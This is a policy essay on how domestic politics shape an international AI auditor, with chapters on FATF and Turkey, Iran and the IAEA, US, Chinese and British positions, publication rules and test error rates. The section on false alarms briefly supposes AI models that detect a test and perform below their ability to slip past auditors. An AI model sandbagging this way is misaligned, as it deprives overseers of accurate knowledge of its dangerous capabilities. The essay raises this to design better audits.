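### Citing money-laundering rules against critics

A government can also use an international standard to justify acting against people it already dislikes. Recommendation 8 in FATF's standards on money laundering and terrorist financing covers non-profit organisations. The first version, from 2001, described them as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. It let governments decide which non-profits to supervise and how strictly, and FATF's reviewers gave governments credit for acting.

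In 2019 FATF's review of Turkey found weaknesses in how the country dealt with terrorist financing, including its supervision of non-profits. In December 2020 the Turkish parliament passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and the government said it was meeting FATF's standards. Only a handful of the law's 43 articles dealt with weapons financing. Others let the interior ministry inspect associations every year and suspend board members whom prosecutors were investigating for terrorism offences. Critics of the government had good reason to worry, because prosecutors had brought terrorism charges against many journalists, lawyers and activists.

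The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Turkey on its grey list in October 2021 and urged the government to supervise non-profits according to their actual risk, without disrupting legitimate work. Turkey left the list in June 2024.

FATF also changed the standard, but slowly. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable, which it had introduced fifteen years earlier. In 2021 it began studying the unintended consequences of its rules, and the study listed undue targeting of non-profits among them. In 2023 it rewrote Recommendation 8 to call for focused, proportionate measures based on risk.

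The Turkish government had been closing organisations that criticised it since the failed coup of 2016, so it would probably have tightened its control without the FATF standard. The standard mainly made the law easier to defend abroad, especially to governments that had asked for tougher rules. Such laws are easier to defend when the standard is broadly worded and reviewers look for missing laws but pay little attention to excessive ones. An AI standard on harmful or destabilising content would be much easier to misuse than one on whether a model can help make a virus.

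### Suspending inspections in Iran

Ending cooperation with an international body is the most visible way for politicians to use it at home. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. The next day, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. On 25 June, the Iranian parliament voted 221 to 0, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The president put the law into effect on 2 July, and the agency's inspectors left the country two days later.

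The law made inspectors' return conditional on the safety of nuclear sites and scientists, and left the decision to the Supreme National Security Council, a small body of senior officials. Parliament could therefore take a hard position in public while diplomats kept some room to negotiate. A few inspectors returned in late August, and on 9 September the foreign minister met in Cairo and agreed terms for further inspections. Britain, France and Germany had already started a process that restored UN sanctions later that month. In November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void after the IAEA's board again voted to criticise the country.

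The Iranian parliament's vote to suspend IAEA inspections and its timing are well documented, but the motives are harder to separate. Members probably acted partly to show resolve at home, since they had no quick military answer to the bombing and could withdraw inspection rights in a day. But Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of helping the attackers, so some of them may have believed that inspectors made the country less safe. Suspension also gave Iran something to bargain with in later talks.

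Legislators are most likely to suspend cooperation with inspectors after a public humiliation, when they can link the inspectors to whoever caused it. For AI, this might happen after a cyberattack that used a software flaw only the developer and the auditor had known about. Members of Congress could then demand that foreign testers leave American laboratories, even though no one had yet established how the attackers learned of the flaw.

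### The American case against a global regulator

The Trump administration started campaigning against international AI oversight before any oversight body existed. On 22 September 2026, the day after leaders called for control of frontier models, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he calls superintelligence. Anews reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the phrase "globalist scheme of control" to the Security Council the next day.

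Kratsios had already stated this position a year earlier, in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The leaders' call therefore can't have caused the position, though it gave Trump and Kratsios something to argue against.

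The slogan rests on an argument about who answers to voters. Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He had made the argument more fully in New Delhi that February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that governance must be local because it has to serve particular people with particular needs. A country with very few doctors might reasonably accept a medical AI system that a richer country would reject. A global regulator would impose the same decision on both countries, and voters in either country would be unable to remove that regulator.

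Kratsios added that rules built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared this to the way he thinks fear held back nuclear power for decades, and warned that governments could turn central control adopted for safety into a tool of tyranny. Supporters of his view could also point out that a mistake in a global standard affects everyone at once, whereas countries that set their own rules can learn from one another's mistakes.

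These are good arguments against a global body that writes and enforces rules, but weaker ones against an auditor that reports to national authorities and leaves the decisions to them. A Kenyan health regulator can't choose well for Kenyans without knowing what an American model can do, and Kenyan voters can't remove anyone in California. Kratsios also promised other countries AI "within your borders, under your control", but four months later a US government order cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. The two sides differ most on whether a dangerous model would cause harm abroad before its home state dealt with it, in which case local rules in the affected countries would come too late.

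Trump has taken the message directly to Americans. In September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The post shows that he uses the message at home, but the idea that it wins votes is an inference. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans chose national and international rules about equally often. The message does please people who already agree with it. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, for example, praised the 2025 speech for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy.

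Commercial interest would explain the US position even if voters played no part in it. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* observes that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than a country with none.

The US government has also won some support abroad for its position. In early September, all G20 members backed American-led principles that favor existing regulators over new ones, and rules that address demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A text from the same meeting, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with AI's benefits for productivity and growth. Less than three weeks later, G20 members Germany, Canada and Australia signed the leaders' call to explore a new international body. Their governments can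 defend both positions because the principles are non-binding and mostly concern domestic regulation, but American officials can now cite the principles against them.

### Private talks between Washington and Beijing

While Trump rejected global control in public, his officials were negotiating with China. In May the Chinese government had confirmed plans for a formal dialogue with the US on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a Chinese vice premier in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that the proposal resembled a request Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just made to the Security Council.

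On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later President Xi Jinping, standing beside him at the White House, said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both, but its statement used "AI" where the American one used "SI" (superintelligence), according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

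The two presidents met again in November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in his remarks there, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

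Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of such an agreement in any written statement after the talks.

Roytburg sees a gap between Trump's public position and his private diplomacy. The sovereignty argument is against bodies placed above governments, and Kratsios has said that the United States supports international dialogue, so the two are easier to reconcile than they look. Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president is much harder to reconcile with joint guardrails.

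A deal between two presidents has domestic advantages over an international auditor. Trump can take the credit, no foreign staff enter an American laboratory, and nobody publishes a report that might embarrass him. It could also give him the cover that Vreeland describes, since restrictions on American companies are easier to defend if Chinese companies face them too. All this is inference. KJZZ notes that the announcement came during a series of technology outages and after voters in both parties had shown opposition to unlimited data-centre growth, but no public evidence shows that Trump was responding to either.

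The hotline is still mostly an outline. The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer at each end. An investor raised both questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that a more basic problem is that American officials might have nothing to pass on. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The Chinese government has wide power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies and has no central testing body.

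Lee and Hedlin put the budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The Associated Press puts the US figure at about $10 million. With either budget, US officials would struggle to check much of what the companies told them.

### China's case for a UN role

The Chinese government supports international oversight in principle and objects to small groups that exclude it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking a technological monopoly and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to dpa-AFX. Fu argued that rival groups would produce incompatible technical standards, making the world less secure, and would press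 smaller countries to choose one side's technology.

This is a serious objection to the certification plan, under which a core group of states would decide which countries may trade in AI products and chips. Poorer countries have reason to share this objection. According to Roytburg, Pakistan told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In the experiment by Gallego and colleagues, people in six countries also preferred agreements with many members and UN leadership.

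China's conduct weakens the argument somewhat. No major Western democracy has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in July, according to Roytburg. Xi also wants the United States to loosen its chip export controls, and complaints about monopoly support that demand. Backing a UN role requires little of the Chinese government until someone asks it to admit inspectors to a laboratory in Beijing. If it refused, its Security Council veto would help it resist any penalty.

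There is much less evidence of politicians using international oversight at home in China than in the United States. Fu was speaking mainly to other governments. Roytburg thinks Xi's words about human control let China appear as the responsible party, but this too concerns China's image abroad. Chinese leaders may want credit at home for giving the country a leading role in world affairs, but that is a guess.

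Fu also said that technology companies should counter misinformation and hate speech, which many democracies want too. But if an AI auditor's standard included this requirement, governments could cite it when they silenced critics, as Turkey's government cited FATF. The Chinese government already has the domestic laws it needs to control speech, so the danger would be greater in countries where courts or foreign donors still restrain the government.

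### What Britain wants from its institute and the G20

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, has made AI safety the main goal of the country's G20 presidency. In September he promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would work toward a single set of global principles and standards, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027.

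Burnham's four principles are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed technical standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries and to companies that want their models evaluated. Britain has few frontier developers, so the institute's expertise is one of the main things the country can offer in negotiations. That expertise depends partly on American goodwill, as the autumn dispute over access to new models showed.

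The institute also provided evidence for Burnham's case in a letter he cited to the committee. The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

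An anonymous source told Politico, in a report summarised by the Greek outlet Enikos, that Burnham had asked for a letter setting out the institute's strongest concerns, timed for his appearance before the committee. Some officials thought he simply needed a news story for the 90-minute hearing, which his allies deny. Even if the letter is entirely accurate, an institute that writes on a prime minister's timetable will find it harder to convince the opposition or a foreign government that it is neutral.

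Burnham may also be using the negotiations to delay legislation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, and that ten days later Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a national law. His motive is not documented. If he wants delay, he is doing the reverse of what Lacalle did in Uruguay, using an international agreement as an excuse to wait rather than to act.

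Burnham has other reasons to wait. A British law passed first might conflict with the compact, and companies that work in many countries would prefer one set of rules. He also said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, which would be odd if he only wanted to delay. His priority will be clearer if the talks stall and he has to decide whether to introduce a bill anyway.

The talks could easily stall. According to Enikos, a member of parliament from Burnham's Labour party called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. British officials describe two steps. At first, companies would largely supervise their own compliance with technical standards. A formal global agreement would come later, probably against resistance from the United States, China or both. The first step alone would let Burnham announce a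 success in Manchester without creating an independent auditor.

### Design choices that invite or discourage each use

An auditor's founders can change how much each tactic pays.

| Use | Choices that invite it | Choices that discourage it | Cost of discouraging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning against the body | Findings that accuse named people; staff who freely choose whom to examine | Findings about systems and procedures; an audit schedule fixed years ahead | Executives who break the rules escape personal blame |
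| Blaming it for unpopular laws | Confidential advice that ministers can describe as they like | A public list of what the standard requires and what it leaves to each government | Ministers lose some cover for laws that would reduce risk |
| Citing its standards against critics | Broad duties on harmful content; reviewers who only look for missing laws | A closed list of technical risks; lower grades for laws that go too far | The auditor ignores some real harms |
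| Suspending cooperation to show resolve | One all-or-nothing right of access | Separate rights for visits, records and remote tests; suspensions that expire | States gain a lawful way to interrupt audits |

Some founders may want ministers to be able to blame the auditor for unpopular laws. A minister who privately wants to restrain a powerful developer could argue in cabinet that an international obligation requires it. If the auditor's requirements were listed publicly, ministers could still make that argument when the obligation was real, but they would be exposed if they blamed the auditor for something it didn't require. Britain's G20 compact could include such a list, so that signatories couldn't cite the compact as a reason to postpone laws it doesn't cover.

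Giving governments lower grades for excessive laws would help civic groups, but it could make the auditor easier to campaign against. If reviewers had marked Turkey down for its law on associations, the government could have said that foreigners were defending terrorists. Reviewers would be harder to attack if they compared each law with the written list of risks and left others to judge the government's motives.

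Fixed schedules and impersonal findings would have deprived Kenyatta and Ruto of much of what they used politically, but a criminal court has to accuse individuals. An AI auditor could instead name the model, the test it failed and the national authority responsible for acting. A developer's chief executive could still complain of persecution, but would have less to support the claim than a defendant facing prison.

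The agreement could make suspension less damaging by letting a state stop site visits after an attack or a serious leak while remote tests continue. The suspension would follow the same 30-day renewal rule as the presidential veto over tests. Legislators could then respond to an angry public without passing a law that their successors would have to repeal. This clause would not have restrained Iran's parliament in June 2025, days after foreign aircraft bombed the country, but most disputes over AI audits will probably begin with much smaller incidents.

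## Publishing findings and checking whether support holds

Many disputes over AI audits will begin when the auditor publishes a finding. Until then, only engineers, lawyers and a few officials know what the tests showed. After publication, ministers, political candidates and competitors can use the result for their own purposes.

National testers have already seen this happen. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI (2026) presented its next major finding on DeepSeek more usefully, estimating that the V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the frontier.

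Politicians also notice what a tester doesn't publish. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI no longer published its results on how models manipulate their outputs. Founders of an international auditor should therefore write the publication rules before the first audit. If they wait, every decision to publish or withhold a result will look like a decision about a particular company or country.

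### What to publish and what to hold back

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes its regulators, and give the public a standard summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance. They suggest the company could publish a summary and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. An international body should publish its own summary, because other governments have less reason to trust the company's wording.

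The table shows one way to divide the information.

| Information | Developer | Home state's regulator | Other member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for each risk, scope and level of assurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons, vote count and company's reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without dangerous details |
| A weakness that attackers could use | At once | At once | That it exists and how to limit the harm | After repair, or in general terms after 90 days |
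| The model's dangerous answers | A description | Yes | Cleared specialists only | No |
| Secret test questions | Only after the auditor retires them | Only to repeat a test | Only to repeat a test | No |

Developers will dislike getting only a description of the dangerous answers, since it makes the fault harder to fix, but the full answers could reveal the secret questions.

American law offers a useful compromise on when to publish weaknesses in how a company manages risk. When the PCAOB, the board that inspects US audit firms, finds faults in a firm's system of quality control, it publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, as PCAOB's *Remediation* explains. PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports for this reason on 1 September 2026. The rule gives firms a strong incentive to fix the faults, but their clients may rely on a badly run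 auditor for a year without knowing it. An AI developer can replace its main model several times in a year, so a limit of 60 or 90 days would be better for AI audits.

Readers will try to turn any result into a verdict on the whole company. The PCAOB warns that its inspection reports are not meant as a "balanced report card or overall rating tool". An AI auditor could reduce this problem by publishing a separate result for each risk and never an overall grade.

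Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a developer rewrites the safeguards on a model that has passed, a public register should list the result as expired until the auditor has checked the new version. Otherwise the developer could keep advertising a pass that no longer applies to its product.

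### Replies, appeals and dissent

A company should be able to correct mistakes before publication but not negotiate the conclusion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works when the Commission is considering a fine under the EU's AI Act. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file if they agree not to show it to the company. The developer can also object that an expert who tested its model was not independent. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

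Twenty-one days is reasonable for a fine but too long for a dangerous model that is due for release next week. The Commission can act sooner in urgent cases and can keep a model off the market on initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. An international auditor without that power should alert member governments at once, give the company perhaps five working days to reply, and then publish.

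The U.S. Code requires the PCAOB to attach an audit firm's response to the inspection report, minus confidential material. Readers can then judge the objection, and the firm can't claim it was ignored. A firm that still disagrees has 30 days to ask the SEC, the financial regulator, for a review, but the statute bars the usual court appeal of the SEC's decision. European developers have a stronger right, because under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

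For AI, the kind of appeal should depend on what the company disputes. If the company says the model cannot do what the auditor found it could do, another team should test the same version, since judges have no better way to find out. Arbitrators could settle disputes about procedure or about what to redact. If a national regulator restricts the model because of the finding, the company can challenge the restriction in that country's courts. The finding should stay public during the appeal, marked as under appeal. Otherwise a company could appeal every bad result and release a successor before anyone ruled.

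Some testers on a panel will disagree with the majority. The International Court of Justice publishes signed dissents, whereas the EU's Court of Justice publishes none, partly to protect its judges from pressure by the governments that appoint them. An AI auditor needs to disclose real scientific doubt, but signed dissents would invite people to count votes by nationality. It could publish dissents without names and keep the signed versions in the locked record that member states can inspect later. A company would certainly quote the dissent in its defence, but that would do far less damage than a dissent that leaked after the auditor had presented the finding as unanimous.

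### Brazilian audits and the ballot box

The best evidence that published audits change votes comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts and inspecting building work. The government sent the auditors' reports to prosecutors and the local council, posted summaries online and gave them to the media.

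In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the timing of the lottery as an experiment. They studied 373 first-term mayors who could stand again in October 2004. The government released audits of 205 mayors before the election and 168 afterwards, too late for voters to use the findings. Ferraz and Finan counted reported cases of rigged tenders, diverted money and inflated bills, and compared mayors with the same number of violations.

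About 40 per cent of eligible mayors normally won re-election. On average, the rate was 3.6 points lower when an audit came before the election, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the effect depended on what the auditors found. Where they had found two violations, releasing the report before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 points, and where they had found three, by almost 14. In places with a local radio station, mayors gained 17 points if auditors had found no corruption.

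Ferraz and Finan attribute the pattern to what voters already believed. Most voters expected some corruption, so they punished only mayors who turned out to be worse than usual and rewarded those who were clean.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The estimates of 7 and 14 points exclude 11 municipalities with more than five violations. With those included, the same method gives an effect per violation about half as large, and that effect could be due to chance. A more flexible model that includes every municipality gives a larger loss for three violations, 17.7 points.

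An audit of an AI company should affect votes less than the Brazilian audits did. Brazilian voters could remove the mayor responsible, but voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and their vote on a president who ignored an audit would also depend on prices, wars and much else. The Brazilian auditors were also fellow citizens looking for theft, which nobody defends in public, whereas some Americans would side with the company if foreign testers failed an American model.

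The public's expectations probably matter for AI audits too. Most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies, so they would learn little from mild criticism of a developer. A clean result from a credible auditor might help that developer a good deal, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. The radio result suggests that the auditor should also brief local journalists in each country rather than rely on its own website.

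Because findings can affect votes, politicians will argue about when the auditor releases them. An international body could hardly observe a quiet period before every member state's elections. If 32 member states each hold a national election every four years, there are eight a year on average, and a 60-day quiet period before each adds up to 480 days a year. A quiet period only before elections in the developer's home state would be practical, but it would hide bad news when voters could use it, and so favor whoever was in power.

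The auditor would do better to publish every finding a fixed number of days after testing ends, regardless of the political calendar. It would sometimes publish a week before an American election and anger people, but it could show that it had set the date months earlier, before anyone knew what the tests would find.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Some published findings will be wrong, even if the auditor is competent and honest. Suppose it audits 40 models in a year, 4 of which are over the danger threshold, and that its test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The auditor can then expect 3.6 correct alarms (4 × 0.9) and 1.8 false ones (36 × 0.05). A third of the expected alarms are false because there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones.

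The auditor could fail a model only if the model also fails a second, independent test with the same error rates. Expected false alarms would fall to 0.09 a year (36 × 0.05²), or about one every 11 years. But a dangerous model would have to fail both tests to be caught, so the expected number missed would rise from 0.4 to 0.76 a year [4 × (1 − 0.9²)]. If failing either test were enough, the auditor would miss almost no dangerous models but raise many more false alarms.

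| Rule | Tests a year | False alarms | Missed dangers | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Two tests, and the model must fail both | 45 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 3% |
| Two tests, and failing either is enough | 75 | 3.51 | 0.04 | 47% |
| Two tests, with a third if they disagree | 84 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6% |

Testing every model twice and settling disagreements with a third test produces fewer false passes and fewer false failures than testing once. It roughly doubles the work, but the extra few million dollars would be small compared with the cost of wrongly failing a leading model.

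These figures depend on the tests being independent, which they often won't be. Two teams may use the same published questions, the same software or the same idea of how a criminal would proceed. Suppose half of each test's false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share. Then 2.5 per cent of safe models will fail both tests, and about 0.9 false alarms a year will remain after the second test, ten times as many as with independent tests.

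A shared blind spot is worse, because if half of the missed dangers come from models that detect a test and perform below their ability, 0.2 dangerous models a year will get past any number of similar tests. The second team should use a different method, such as examining the model's internals while the first team questions it. Both teams should also register their questions and pass marks in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can accuse them of moving the threshold after seeing the result.

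No experiment shows whether an AI auditor would lose more support by overstating a danger or by warning of it too late, but the World Health Organization has made both errors. In June 2009 it declared a flu pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared, and a year later the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused it of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. In 2014 it waited until August to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. The epidemic killed over 11,000 people, and independent reviewers condemned the delay. Some observers thought the criticism over flu had made the organisation more hesitant.

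A false alarm about an AI model would quickly reduce support for the auditor, mainly in the company's home state, where the company could put its own experts on television. A missed danger would not affect support until somebody used the model to cause harm, but it could then destroy confidence everywhere, especially in countries like Kenya that had relied on the auditor. The auditor's staff will feel pressure every week to avoid false alarms, but perhaps only once in ten years to avoid missing dangers, so they are likely to become too lenient. Publishing the expected rate of both errors each year would help, because a single false alarm would then be less surprising.

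After a serious mistake, the auditor would also have to decide whether to change its rules or defend them. Choi and Sommerer (2026), in *The Legitimacy of IO Resilience*, have designed an experiment in four countries on how people judge this choice. They expect people to favor change when a crisis comes from outside the body and to prefer that it keep its rules when the crisis began inside, but they have not yet reported results. An auditor that had passed a dangerous model would probably have to change its tests whatever the public preferred.

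### Measuring support over time

Even a correct finding can be unpopular, so the auditor needs to know whether people object to one decision or to the body itself. Surveys should ask separately how much confidence people have in the auditor and whether it was right to fail a particular model. Half the respondents, chosen at random, should answer the question about confidence before they read about any decision.

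If approval of the decision falls while confidence in the auditor holds, people are disagreeing with the auditor as they might with a court. It is more worrying if confidence falls even among people who thought the decision was right.

The surveys have to be fairly large. With 1,000 people in each, a change of less than about 4 points between two surveys could easily be chance. For supporters of a party that makes up a third of the sample, the figure is nearly 8 points. Surveying 3,000 people each time would bring it back to about 4.

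Polls alone would be falsely reassuring, as they were in Guatemala, where the president expelled CICIG while it was still very popular. The auditor should therefore also watch what politicians, companies and finance ministries do.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Ordinary friction | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | The same questions every six months, by country and party | Approval of one decision falls | Confidence falls among people who approved of the decision |
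| Elite statements | Speeches and interviews, sorted by party and by target | Politicians attack one finding | Leaders of a second large party question whether the body should exist |
| Access | Days from request to access; refusals and the reasons given | One delay over security checks | Longer delays at several developers in one country |
| Payments | Days late, compared with the state's own habits | A state that always pays late does so again | A punctual state misses a deadline, or legislators withhold the money |
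| Laws | Bills, statutes and court rulings that mention the body | A proposal to narrow one power | A bill that forbids funding or cooperation |

Laws can also show that support is growing. If a parliament requires its regulator to respond to the auditor's findings, a later government has to repeal that requirement publicly before it can ignore them. Because such laws change slowly, they are a much better guide to whether the auditor could survive a hostile minister than to current opinion.

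Changes in access would probably give the earliest warning that support is weakening. In Britain's dispute over Mythos 5.1, a log of waiting times for access might have shown a problem before the press reported the White House's request.

A university or polling institute should collect these figures and publish them, because the auditor's managers would be tempted to explain away bad ones. Someone should also decide beforehand how to respond to each warning sign. For example, two late payments in a row could lead to a meeting with the finance ministry and the legislature's budget committee before the debt grows large enough for politicians to campaign on.

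### Which warning signs predict exit

Loud criticism does not reliably predict which states will leave an international organization. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. States were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when their relative power was declining. Both results fit the idea that withdrawal is a form of bargaining. A state that is always outvoted can't get what it wants from inside, and a declining state has more leverage now than it will have later.

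Contrary to two popular explanations, populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave, and neither were members of organisations with more authority. Limiting an auditor to monitoring may help it win ratification, but on this evidence it won't by itself stop states from leaving. The finding on nationalism is contested, since the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2022 that nationalism does drive withdrawals.

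States carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. If the auditor treated each threat as a crisis, states would learn that threats bring concessions. But a 10 per cent chance of losing a member is still far above normal, because states usually stay in an organisation for decades. Some threats also win concessions. In 2018 the US government announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, then negotiated lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended.

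An auditor should therefore record how often each state is outvoted and how far its positions are from the other members'. These would be better predictors than the tone of a president's speeches. However, the research covers organisations of every kind, few of which inspect anything, so an auditor can use it to rank risks but not to forecast what one government will do.

By these measures the United States would be a risky member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that it has moved away from other countries on arms control, climate and human rights. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies. Only six were formal intergovernmental organisations, as the two researchers explain in Good Authority, and the list left out those where American influence is greatest, such as the World Bank and the UN itself. They also suspect Trump wanted to show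 voters he was acting against waste and "woke" policies. The choice of bodies is another argument for letting the United States delay a finding for a limited time. China's government, whose power is growing, has more reason to stay and wait for better terms.

A dissatisfied state may also stay and obstruct. The US government has withheld UN dues and blocked the appointment of World Trade Organization judges without leaving either organisation. This could hurt an auditor more than a departure would, because the other members could not fill the blocked posts.

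Most departures don't lead other states to leave, but a powerful member's exit makes further departures more likely. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, perhaps because Britain did or because they shared its complaints. Organisations usually survive a withdrawal, though losing a founding member raises the risk of collapse. An auditor that lost the United States would still exist legally, but it would have few leading models left to test outside China.

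Most organisations require six months' to a year's notice of withdrawal, which gives the other members time to negotiate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise those members not to treat a withdrawal announcement as final. They also recommend regular reviews with all members, so that complaints come up before any state threatens to leave and no state gets a private deal by protesting loudly. An AI agreement should require a full year's notice and keep the auditor's access open throughout. Otherwise, a government could give notice on the day a bad result was due and shut the testers out immediately.

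About half the states that withdraw eventually return. The United States has left UNESCO twice and rejoined twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. An AI auditor should make returning easy but attach a condition. A former member could rejoin by simple notice within five years if its developers first submitted every frontier model they had released since it left and still offered to customers.
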